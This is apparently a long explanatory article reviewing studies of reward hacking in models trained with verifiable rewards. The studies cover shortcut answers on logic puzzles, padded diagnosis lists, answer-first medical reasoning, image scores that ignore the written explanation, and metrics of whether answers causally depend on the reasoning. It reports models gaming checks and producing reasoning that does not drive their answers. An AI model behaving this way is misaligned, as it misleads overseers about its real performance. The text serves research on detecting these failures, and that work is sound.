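The test set had 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers, and every model got one attempt per puzzle. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, gave 368 shortcut answers. GPT-5 Mini gave 83 at its highest reasoning setting, the open model OLMo-3.1 32B gave 13, and GPT-5 gave 4. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues classify as not trained with RLVR, gave none.

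Adding the shortcuts to the real solutions shows what an extensional check would have reported on the 250 hardest puzzles:

| Model | Found a real rule | Gave a shortcut | Would pass the extensional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | under 1% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini (high) | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The weakest of the three GPT-5 models would have come first.

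The paper's data don't fully support its description of shortcuts as systematic in models trained with RLVR. Two other OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR produced none, and GPT-5 Nano alone accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. The team's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* has since added many more models. OpenAI's o3 Mini produced 140 shortcuts there, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and the newer GPT-5.4 Mini produced none. The paper also had to rely on assumptions about how OpenAI trained its models. RLVR may well cause the shortcuts where they appear, but most reasoning models on the leaderboard produce few or none.

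More thinking did not have a consistent effect either. GPT-5 Mini went from 0 shortcuts at low effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that models use extra computation to find loopholes. On the leaderboard, however, GPT-5 Nano rose from 70 to 368 and then fell to 325, and the open model GPT-OSS 120B rose from 4 to 57 and then fell to 11. Difficulty had a clearer effect. About 460 of the roughly 500 shortcuts in the paper came from the harder half of the puzzles, where a real rule is hardest to find.

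### Training with a stricter check

A training experiment gives better evidence about cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They trained both on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one copy using the extensional check and the other using the check with renamed objects. The maximum reward was 10.

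In the first run, the team scored the outputs with both checks throughout training. The two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. This is one pair of runs on one small model, but the runs differed only in the check, so they are good evidence that the model learned to list because of the loophole.

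Listing probably spreads once it appears because GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when it is the only one in its group. On a hard puzzle, a list may be the only output that passes.

Researchers disagree about how much a faulty check matters. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts work in which training tolerated up to 20% noise in the verifier with work in which training amplified the errors. The difference may depend partly on whether the errors are random. Random errors reward different bad outputs each time, so the model has nothing to learn from them. But a list of names passes an extensional check every time, so the model can learn to produce one.

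A developer watching only the extensional score in the first run would have seen steady progress. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), this is a general problem, because even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. The paper proposes a correction that relies on auditing some responses to see whether they are actually correct. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking the verifier with test outputs before training starts. For the train puzzles, trying a plain list of names would have exposed the flaw.

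### Schedules that don't follow from the sorting

A list of train names looks wrong to a reader. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, studied a less visible failure, in which the output resembles the intended procedure but the procedure doesn't seem to produce the answer. They used two kinds of problem and kept only problems with exactly one best solution, so that they could check more than the final number.

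One kind asks for the largest set of activities that do not overlap. Suppose five groups want to use the same room:

| Group | Time requested |
|---|---|
| A | 9:00 to 10:30 |
| B | 10:00 to 11:00 |
| C | 10:30 to 12:30 |
| D | 12:00 to 13:00 |
| E | 8:00 to 9:30 |

The standard method sorts the groups by finishing time, which gives E, A, B, C, D, and then takes each group that starts after the last chosen one has ended. It takes E, skips A, takes B, skips C and takes D, so the answer is 3.

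In the other kind, the task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the longest run of rising numbers that can be left after deleting entries without reordering the rest. In 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, that subsequence is 335, 452, 606, so the answer is again 3. Both tasks have small whole numbers as answers, so lucky guesses are fairly common.

Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO under several rewards. The simplest was 1 for the correct number. Another, used only for the subsequence task, gave 90% of its weight to the number and 10% to the format. Two rewards depended on the chosen items. The exact-match reward was 1 only if the whole sequence was correct, while the prefix reward was the fraction of the sequence that was correct before the first error, minus 0.1 if the length was wrong. A final reward, used in scheduling, depended only on whether the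 model sorted the activities correctly.

They sampled 256 outputs per test problem and took the most common answer. For scheduling, the shares of problems with the right result were:

| Reward | Right number | Right schedule |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Number only | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Exact match | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Prefix | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Sorting only | about 0 | about 0 |

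The second row supports the optimistic theorem of Wen and colleagues, since a reward for the number alone also produced many more correct schedules.

With the same reward on subsequences, the model dropped its reasoning within a few updates and gave terse answers, much as at Meta. It got the number right more often than before but rarely identified the right sequence. Adding the format reward kept the responses long, but the sequences were still rarely right. Nearly all responses now contained Python code, up from 35% before training, yet the model did not work through the code to get its answer. Rewarding the sequence raised the share of correct sequences from about 0.08 to 0.42 with exact match and 0.40 with the prefix reward.

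Trained models usually began by writing a "sorted" list of activities, as the standard method requires. Under the exact-match reward, that list was fully correct in only 2% of cases, although most of the schedules were right. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the schedule does not reliably depend on the sorting step.

This is suggestive but indirect evidence about whether the schedules depend on the sorted lists, since the researchers did not edit the lists to see whether the schedules changed. A list with two late activities swapped counts as wrong but could still lead to the right schedule. On average, the longest correctly ordered stretch covered about half of the activities, so some of the sorting may have been useful.

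Rewarding the sorting directly taught the model to submit the sorted list as its final schedule, overlaps included, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. An equal mix of rewards for number, sequence and sorting restored accuracy but did not improve the sorting. Alam and Rastogi also tried rewarding sorting first and the number afterwards. After 10 updates on sorting the model could still recover, but after 30 it failed to improve even on its training problems. Rewarding an intermediate step can thus teach the model to produce that step without using it to solve the problem.

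They also tried to identify how the models were answering the subsequence problems instead. A statistical model using simple features of the input, such as the number of entries and how often the values rise, could predict most of the variation in the trained models' answers (R² between 0.74 and 0.87), but none of it in the untrained model's. They read this as a sign of learned heuristics. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct answer also depends on these features, so a model that solved every problem properly would be predictable too. The gap between how often the models got the number right and how often they got the sequence right is stronger evidence.

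### Answering first in medical exams

A model can also guess correctly on multiple-choice medical questions. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 such questions. The reward was −1 for a broken format, 0 for a wrong letter and 1 for the right one.

The model first learned the format, then became more concise, and then started opening its thinking with a sentence such as "The correct answer is C", followed by a brief justification. Later it put step-by-step reasoning before the thinking tags and little more than the answer inside them. Towards the end, most of the reasoning moved back inside the tags, though some of these behaviours remained.

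Zhang and colleagues call both habits reward hacking. A language model writes from left to right, so reasons that follow "The correct answer is C" cannot have influenced that first statement. Reasoning outside the tags, however, comes before the answer and may have contributed to it, so its main fault is that it is in the wrong place.

When the team tried to penalise early answers, the model revealed the answer in other wordings. Its accuracy still looked good, and on health questions from a different test it scored about 8 percentage points higher than a model trained to imitate the answers alone.

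### Penalties for the form of the reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, added a penalty for each of the two habits:

total reward = 1.0 × binary reward − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The binary reward is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published formula does not define a reward for a right answer in the wrong format, which is what a successful hack produces.

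For the answer penalty, a separate model turns the text inside the thinking tags into a vector and compares it with the vectors of typical giveaways, such as "the correct answer is". If the closest match exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity. A right answer with a similarity of 0.8 would then earn 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The structure penalty is a fixed amount that applies when too many words come before the thinking tag. The limit was around 45 or 50 words in the reported tests.

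The answer penalty does not account for where the block gives away the answer. A one-line block that announces the answer will closely resemble the listed phrases, but a long block that opens with the answer and then justifies it probably won't, because the rest of the text dilutes the match. The model therefore has an incentive to write more, whether or not it has already chosen an option.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 exam questions and tested them on 200 questions from the same exam and 200 health questions from another benchmark. They compared the untuned models with two kinds of tuned version. The first had supervised training on step-by-step explanations and, according to the paper, ordinary RLVR. The second also had the new reward. The "hacking rate" is the share of responses that set off either detector.

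| Model | Accuracy, same exam | Hacking rate, same exam | Accuracy, other benchmark | Hacking rate, other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, untuned | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2, supervised | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, composite reward | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5, untuned | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5, supervised | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
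| Qwen2.5, composite reward | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The composite reward clearly made Qwen's responses tidier, but it is hard to see a benefit for Llama. Llama's hacking rate on the familiar exam fell from 0.11 to 0.06, or by about ten responses, but the untuned model's rate was even lower. On the other benchmark, the composite reward gave the worst results of the three.

The measurement has the same weakness as Meta's rubric score, because the detectors that count the hacks also set the penalties during training.

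Two further evaluations used judges other than the detectors, without much success. GPT-4o and MedGemma, a medical model from Google, graded 50 responses from the Llama model trained with the composite reward, and their scores for reasoning quality had a correlation of only 0.055. In a survey, 15 people without clinical training compared ten pairs of responses from the composite-reward model and the untuned one. They preferred the composite-reward model 74 times and the untuned model 25 times, a ratio of about three, although the paper's text reports "more than five". They could easily have preferred answers that were more fluent and orderly but no more faithful.

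One of the published responses shows that a judgment of form can miss a plainly hallucinated rationale. The case describes a confused man whose blood salicylate level is normal. The model's response starts with its answer, then diagnoses salicylate poisoning and says the patient is already taking a drug that the case never mentions. MedGemma rated the response compliant overall, and neither penalty compares the explanation with the case.

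The penalties also cannot detect whether a model used its reasoning. A response that gives several relevant sentences and then an option will avoid both penalties, even if the model would have chosen the same option without writing those sentences.

### Diagnoses that match almost anything

A model that writes its own diagnoses, instead of picking from an exam question's fixed options, can use wording that is hard to mark wrong. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, encountered this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 pathology cases. The model reads a case, lists up to ten possible diagnoses, requests further tests and gives a final diagnosis after receiving the results. A larger language model checks whether the correct disease is on the list.

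The model exploited that check by naming broad categories that the checker accepted as matches for many different diseases, and by adding the same rare diseases to every case, which could occasionally produce a match. Like the lists of trains, both kinds of output can cover the right answer without singling it out.

Part of their remedy is a reward that depends on rank. If the correct diagnosis is in position *i* on a list of *n*, the reward is

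e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

where τ controls how quickly the reward falls with position. With τ = 1.5, a correct first entry earns 1 if it stands alone, 0.56 on a list of three and 0.49 on a list of ten. Hua and colleagues used 1.5 only once test results were available. For the first list they set τ to 0.8, and there the reward barely changes between three entries (0.73) and ten (0.71). Padding the first list therefore costs almost nothing as long as the best guess comes first.

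When any list containing the correct disease earned a reward of 1, the first lists averaged 9.56 diagnoses, close to the maximum of ten. The rank-based reward reduced the average to 7.39. The shorter lists contained the correct disease slightly more often (64.8% against 62.4%), which means many of the extra entries had been padding. Accuracy on the final diagnosis rose from 31.4% to 38.2%.

The other part of the remedy penalizes vague or contradictory entries. The checker receives a set of related but wrong diagnoses for the case and treats an entry as too vague if it matches most of them. It also looks for contradictions, such as testicular cancer on the list when the patient has ovarian cancer. Either fault cancels the hit and incurs a penalty of 0.3. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a set of related diagnoses, and Hua and colleagues did not train a comparison model without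 the penalty, so its effect is unknown.

Their own examples suggest that the model still gave vague answers after training. In one case, a 96-year-old woman had a growth on her eyelid that was Kaposi sarcoma. The trained model missed this diagnosis and instead listed fibroma, angiofibroma and eight kinds of "metastatic" tumour, including metastatic lipoma, although a lipoma is by definition benign. It justified all eight with the same sentence, that the diagnosis could not be completely ruled out but needed more evidence.

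The model reached the right diagnosis in the second round. It had asked for molecular tests without naming a target. The simulated laboratory, which has access to the true diagnosis, returned a positive result for HHV-8, the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma. The final answer was correct and cited real evidence, but the model's earlier reasoning had given it no particular reason to look for that virus.

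## Image quality scores that stop depending on the written explanation

In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to see whether the models' answers would change. Neither the team at Meta nor Alam and Rastogi did this. The models rated how good a picture looks. A model first wrote an explanation, for example that the picture was blurred and its colours were faded, and then gave a score from 1 to 5. The reward depended only on the score and the output format. The experiments mainly tested whether the score causally depended on the explanation.

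### Two rewards for agreeing with people

Each image comes with a mean opinion score, the average of the ratings people gave it. Li and colleagues trained models with two existing rewards based on that average. The score reward, from *Q-Insight* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is 1 if the model's score is within a set distance of that average and 0 otherwise.

The rank reward from *VisualQuality-R1* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares images with each other. The model scores every image several times, and the averages and spread of those scores give a probability that one image is better than another. If people preferred the first image, the reward for that pair is the square root of the probability. A probability of 0.81 gives a reward of 0.9, and a probability of 0.25 gives 0.5. The final reward is the average over all the other images in the batch.

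Both papers also make claims about their models' explanations. *Q-Insight* aimed to teach a model to "reason deeply" about quality rather than just score it, and Wu and colleagues call their model's descriptions "contextually rich" and "human-aligned". But *Q-Insight* also found that a model trained only on scores was poor at noticing detailed faults such as compression artefacts, so it added rewards for identifying the distortion's type and severity. Li and colleagues left those rewards out to isolate the effect of scoring.

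They measured accuracy with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the model's scores with the order of the human ratings. It is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With no ties, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of images and d is the difference between an image's two ranks. If a model ranks four images correctly except for exchanging the top two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

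On KADID-10k, a dataset of artificially distorted pictures, training raised the correlation of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model's scores from 0.601 to 0.893 with the score reward and to 0.931 with the rank reward. Part of the gain came from steadier scoring, because a single score from the base model contains a lot of random error. To remove that error, Li and colleagues averaged 512 of the base model's scores for each image. On datasets unlike the training data, this average often matched or beat a single score from a trained model. On images similar to the training data, the trained models were still clearly better, so training had done more there than make the scores steadier.

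### Swapping in another image's explanation

The image can affect the score through the written explanation or directly, with the explanation playing no part. A reward for the score strengthens whichever path produces scores that earn it.

To test whether the score depends on the explanation or directly on the image, Li and colleagues kept the image but replaced the model's explanation with one that the same model had written for a randomly chosen image. A sharp photograph might then come with a description of heavy blur. The score should follow the quality of the other image if it depends on the explanation, and barely change if it depends directly on the picture.

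The table gives results on KADID-10k for base models and models trained on the same dataset. The last column shows how well the scores after the swap matched human ratings of the *other* image.

| Model | Own explanation | Swapped explanation | Change | Match with the other image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.601 | 0.053 | −0.548 | 0.598 |
| 7B, score reward | 0.893 | 0.809 | −0.084 | 0.355 |
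| 7B, rank reward | 0.931 | 0.920 | −0.011 | 0.108 |
| 32B base | 0.576 | −0.038 | −0.614 | 0.584 |
| 32B, score reward | 0.819 | 0.393 | −0.426 | 0.667 |

After the swap, the 7B base model's scores matched the other image about as well as they had matched its own image before. The trained 7B models still mostly scored the image they were given. The 32B model also became less dependent on the explanation, but its scores still followed the wrong text more closely than the image. The 7B results were similar on KonIQ-10k, a dataset of pictures with natural faults. The base model lost 0.683 there, while the models trained on that dataset lost 0.039 and 0.004.

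The explanation still had some influence, even at 7B. With the rank reward, 74% of the scores on KADID-10k moved towards the quality of the other image. Such shifts hardly affect rank correlation if they are too small to change the order of the images.

### Why filler does so little harm

Li and colleagues also replaced each explanation with meaningless filler of the same length. The correlation rose by 0.050 for the 7B base model and by 0.017 for the 32B one, though it should have dropped sharply if these models needed their explanations. For the trained models in the table, it changed by at most 0.013.

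Filler contains no information about quality, so it doesn't conflict with the image, and the model can still score the image directly. A swapped explanation describes the image incorrectly, and the base model evidently gives that description more weight than the image itself, even though it can score the image at least as well without any explanation.

The swap therefore measures whether the text or the image has more influence on the score when the two disagree. In normal use they usually agree, and the test doesn't measure how much each contributes in that case, so the base model's loss of 0.548 does not mean that its explanations normally supply that much of its accuracy. The small losses of the trained 7B models may mean that they give less weight to text, that they read the image with more confidence, or both. Still, if a trained 7B model mentions heavy blur, a reader has little reason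 to assume that the remark lowered the score.

A related experiment supports this reading of the filler result. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked the untuned 32B model to count coloured objects and blocked its access to the image while it wrote its reasoning and answer. Accuracy held up if the prompt listed every object's colour, but fell if the list omitted the colours or was replaced with unrelated text of the same length. Text can replace the image, but only if it contains the information the question requires.

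Shuffling the words of each explanation also had almost no effect, changing the correlation by 0.019 at most. Li and colleagues treat shuffling as another way of removing the content, but it removes less than filler does, because words such as "severe" and "blurry" indicate poor quality in any order.

### Better explanations, less reliance on them

A model could ignore its explanations because they are useless, but that was not the case here. Li and colleagues exchanged explanations between base and trained models, always for the same image. With the score reward, the correlations on KADID-10k were:

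| Model giving the score | Source of the explanation | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.601 | 0.576 |
| Base | Trained | 0.876 | 0.792 |
| Trained | Base | 0.879 | 0.659 |
| Trained | Trained | 0.893 | 0.819 |

The base model gained nearly the whole benefit of training when it used the trained model's explanations. This comes close to showing that the explanations alone are enough, because the base model follows the text so readily, though it could still see the image. But the trained 7B model scored almost as well with the base model's worse explanations as with its own. Training had improved both its explanations and its ability to score images directly, and either improvement was enough for most of the gain.

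The 32B model lost 0.160 when it had to use the base model's explanations, so it still relied on good ones. Li and colleagues note that training had also moved its explanations much further from the base model's usual wording. They suggest that models whose explanations change more may also rely on them more, but two model sizes are too few to establish that.

These tests cover only how a finished model uses its explanations. Writing them may still have helped it learn to score during training.

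### Attention and hidden states

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as Representation*, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined the Q-Insight model's attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. When the model wrote its score, 95% of the attention went to the explanation and 5% to the image. They concluded that reinforcement learning had shifted the basis of the score from the image to the explanation.

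Li and colleagues reply that a model can attend to an explanation without its content determining the score. Osaka and colleagues' results suggest how this can happen. When the 32B model answered counting questions directly, blocking its access to the image during the answer had no observable effect, but blocking access while it processed the question lowered accuracy. Information from the image had already entered the model's internal representation of the text before it answered. Attention to words can therefore carry information that the words do not express.

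Zhao and colleagues also showed that a system, once trained, can score images without writing out its reasoning. They trained a small image model to match pictures directly with the kinds of explanation that Q-Insight writes. The small model scored images about as accurately as Q-Insight with roughly 4% of the parameters.

Li and colleagues also altered the model's hidden state, its internal numerical activity. They found a direction in it that predicted the human rating at the end of the explanation, and shifted the state along that direction by the equivalent of up to one point on the five-point scale. The rank correlation changed by at most 0.005, no more than after a shift in an unrelated direction. They take this as further evidence that the score does not depend on the rating information in the hidden state.

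This is the weakest of their tests. Shifting every image by the same amount could raise every score equally, which would leave the rank correlation unchanged. The shift also affected only the last token of the explanation, so the rest of the text was still available. The base model was as unaffected as the trained ones, even though the swap had shown that the base model's scores follow the text closely, so the test evidently misses at least some kinds of dependence on the explanation.

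### A text cue that predicts the rating

If the reward depends only on agreement with human ratings, anything that goes with high ratings can help to earn it. Li and colleagues tested this by adding an irrelevant or unreliable cue to the prompt. The cue was one of four kinds:

- the letter A or B
- a statement that the image came from a good or a bad source
- a "preliminary rating" of 4.50 or 1.50
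- a neutral sentence that appeared either eight times or once.

For each kind of cue, they trained two 7B models with the score reward on the same images. They matched the cue to the image's quality about 90% of the time for one model and assigned cues at random for the control. They then tested both models with matching cues, reversed cues and no cue. Each cell gives the cue-trained model's rank correlation, with the control's in brackets.

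| Cue | Matching | Reversed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.843 (0.818) | 0.799 (0.819) | 0.821 (0.818) |
| Source | 0.881 (0.823) | −0.027 (0.819) | 0.781 (0.821) |
| Preliminary rating | 0.878 (0.814) | −0.011 (0.817) | 0.760 (0.820) |
| Repeated sentence | 0.891 (0.822) | 0.594 (0.825) | 0.827 (0.823) |

Every cue raised accuracy when it matched image quality. The largest gain came from the repeated sentence, which contains no information about images. Repeating it eight times instead of once for the same picture raised the average score by 0.587 points. Reversing the cue made each cue-trained model do worse than its control, so the extra accuracy did not come from better assessment of the pictures.

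Models trained with the source statement or the preliminary rating did worse than their controls when that cue was removed. They seem to have learned less from the images because they relied on the cue. Reinforcement could also remove reliance on a cue. The base model already followed the preliminary rating closely, but the control model learned to ignore it because it had not helped earn the reward.

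The match between cue and quality was deliberately strong, so these numbers are of little use for estimating how much ordinary models gain from accidental cues. They do show that a model's benchmark score can rise while its judgment of the image stays the same or even gets worse.

### Describing pictures that are not there

The wording of a question often suggests its answer, so models also have cues that nobody planted. A model asked the colour of a banana in a photograph will usually be right if it says "yellow", and it can add that the peel looks yellow without having used the picture. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call this tendency "thinking over seeing", in which models reason plausibly from visual details they have invented. *Evidence-RL* (2026) shows formally that a reward computed only from the question and the answer cannot distinguish such a guess from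 a grounded answer.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave questions from 20 categories, with the images removed, to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. When repeatedly asked to diagnose medical images that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro often reported urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma.

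Without the images, four models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy on six standard benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the descriptions the models invented without images and those based on real images. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written justifications were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

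These experiments show why a correct answer with a detailed visual description is poor evidence that the answer is grounded in the image. They do not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause of the models' behavior, since commercial models go through many kinds of training.

Rewarding mentions of visual evidence can increase reward hacking if the check is crude. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward compared keywords in the output with a reference answer. Another added a penalty for hallucination and a keyword check for visual evidence, which models could satisfy by naming plausible objects. The share of outputs that a much larger model judged to be reward hacking was higher with the second reward at all four model sizes, rising from 25.5% to 27.7%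 for the smallest and from 11.9% to 14.1% for the largest.

Yao and colleagues found the opposite on chart questions when a vision-language model checked the evidence instead. They attribute the difference to the more reliable checker, but the task also changed.

Models can learn to decline to answer when the evidence is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a training method that contrasts the right image for a question with wrong ones. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, it reduced the rate of answers based on invalid images from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models no longer invented evidence when given blank images. Most remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. The models also sometimes declined to answer when the image was valid.

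### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, checked by hand how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning. For each of six benchmarks, they compared the reasoning in 100 correct multiple-choice responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with published solutions. On average, 25 of the 100 had flawed reasoning, from 11 on a science benchmark to 64 on a difficult mathematics one. The paper calls such reasoning "unfaithful", but the check tested whether the reasoning was correct, not whether it produced the answer.

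The 25% comes from the model before reinforcement, so it doesn't measure damage done by an answer-only reward. A separate experiment suggests that models learn less from multiple-choice rewards. On geometry problems, training with answer options raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 12.0 when the model had to supply the answer itself.

Their remedy, self-consistency sampling, adds a reward for stable answers. The model writes a full response, and the program cuts it off partway, often after 80% of the text. The model then completes it several times, each time with a different amount of random noise added to the image. (Researchers also cut reasoning short to measure causal dependence, but here the purpose is to compute a reward.) The consistency reward is

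c × (N − number of different answers) / N

where N is the number of options and c sets the weight. With four options, completions that all choose B earn 0.75c, while completions that choose B, B, C and D earn 0.25c. The usual rewards for accuracy and format still apply.

After training with the consistency reward, the average number of flawed rationales fell from 25.0 to 21.2 per 100 correct answers. Two language models that graded the same responses found similar declines. If the two samples are independent, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. Wang, Xu and colleagues did not check a model trained with the ordinary reward by hand, so the consistency reward may not have caused the decline. The consistency reward improved average accuracy from 57.8% to 65.5% with an algorithm called RLOO, but only from 63.6% to 64.5% with GRPO.

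The method assumes that flawed reasoning leads to varying answers. To support the link between reasoning and answers, Wang, Xu and colleagues took responses with correct reasoning, removed the final answer and had the model complete them again. The model nearly always gave the same answer. But flawed reasoning can also lead to consistent answers. If a response states its choice early, every completion is likely to repeat it, whatever the quality of the argument. Adding noise to the image does not help detect a model that does not use the image, because its answer will stay the same at any noise level.

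## Forty puzzle tasks: whether the answer depends on the reasoning

The image experiments tested whether answers causally depend on the reasoning by swapping explanations in fully trained models, on a single kind of task. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), mostly at Stanford University, tested for this dependence on 40 kinds of puzzle and compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. They also measured sufficiency, which is whether a reader could work out the answer from the written reasoning alone.

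The puzzles come from Reasoning Gym, a library built for this kind of training (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025, *REASONING GYM*). Each of its more than 100 programs generates endless new puzzles of one type at a chosen difficulty, and a rule scores every answer. The types include rotating a grid of numbers, decoding a Caesar cipher, solving a small sudoku and counting the legs of a group of animals. Stojanovski and colleagues gave the tasks many possible answers, partly to make reward hacking harder. A model can't do well by always answering "no", but it can still learn to produce right answers without working them out in writing.

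Yu and colleagues chose tasks that Qwen2.5-3B could sometimes solve before training. They trained it with GRPO on 20,000 examples of each task. The model could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before its answer, and the reward for correctness depended only on the answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The test of dependence builds on one from the AI company Anthropic. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning off partway and made it answer at once. If the model gives the same answer as it does after its full reasoning, the missing text probably made no difference. The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

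Yu and colleagues track the answer's probability instead, which can move even when the answer stays the same. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer after reading the question and the first k tokens of its reasoning, and let p_T be that probability after all T tokens. Their score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is the average distance between the two:

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

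JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, giving that answer or giving another, so the formula is short:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a yes-or-no event with probability p. With logarithms to base 2, JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. (With natural logarithms the maximum is about 0.69, and the paper does not state which it uses.)

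Suppose two models have to count the legs of three cows, four hens and two spiders, and both write the same five steps. The cows have 12 legs, the hens have 8, the spiders have 16, 12 + 8 = 20, and 20 + 16 = 36. The table shows, for each step, how likely each model would be to answer 36 if it had to stop there. Each step counts as one token to keep the calculation short.

| Reasoning so far | First model | Divergence | Second model | Divergence |
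|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.620 |
| Steps 1–2 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.620 |
| Steps 1–3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.620 |
| Steps 1–4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.620 |
| Steps 1–5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| **CIR** | | **0.001** | | **0.496** |

The first model's answer was fixed at 36 almost before it began to write, while the second model's answer depended on the last line of its reasoning. A reader could not tell the models apart because their text is identical.

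A model that settles on its answer midway gets a score in between. If the second model had reached 0.95 after the third step, its CIR would be 0.248. Such cases seem common. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that about 32% to 67% of reasoning tokens on hard benchmarks come after the last change in the model's predicted answer.

Yu and colleagues interpret a CIR near zero to mean that the model's answer was effectively fixed before it started writing, which fits the first model in the table. But CIR is also zero when a model is guessing and the text doesn't help, for example if it gives its final answer a probability of 0.10 at every point. On tasks where accuracy stays low, guessing may explain some of the low CIR scores.

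A high CIR is also ambiguous, because the score depends on when the probability changes but not on why it changes. Four lines of padding followed by "so the answer is 36" could score as high as four lines of arithmetic.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, independently developed a similar measure and used it to detect reward hacking. They cut the reasoning off at several points and recorded how much reward the model would already earn, since a model that has found a loophole tends to earn reward early in its reasoning.

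### What a reader could recover

The second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a verifier. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the rest to the verifier. The verifier has to follow the reasoning step by step without adding outside knowledge, and reply "no answer found" if it can't reach an answer. It does this twice, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two replies match and 0 if they differ.

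The leg-counting steps would pass, because a reader who has never seen the question can still add 20 and 16 after "36" is deleted. Both models would therefore get an SR of 1, although only the second one used what it wrote. A vaguer text, such as "I will multiply the number of each animal by its legs and add the results", should fail, because only a reader with the question could calculate a number from it.

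The measure is permissive, as the team says. A text can pass with steps missing if the verifier can supply them. It can also pass with false steps, because SR never compares the verifier's replies with the correct answer. Taken literally, the formula would count two replies of "no answer found" as a match. The scores near zero for vague texts suggest either that the team excluded such matches or that the verifier often solved the puzzle itself once it saw the question.

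The choice of verifier seems to matter little, at least within one family of models. Scores from GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.97 with those from GPT-4o-mini.

### What training did to the reasoning

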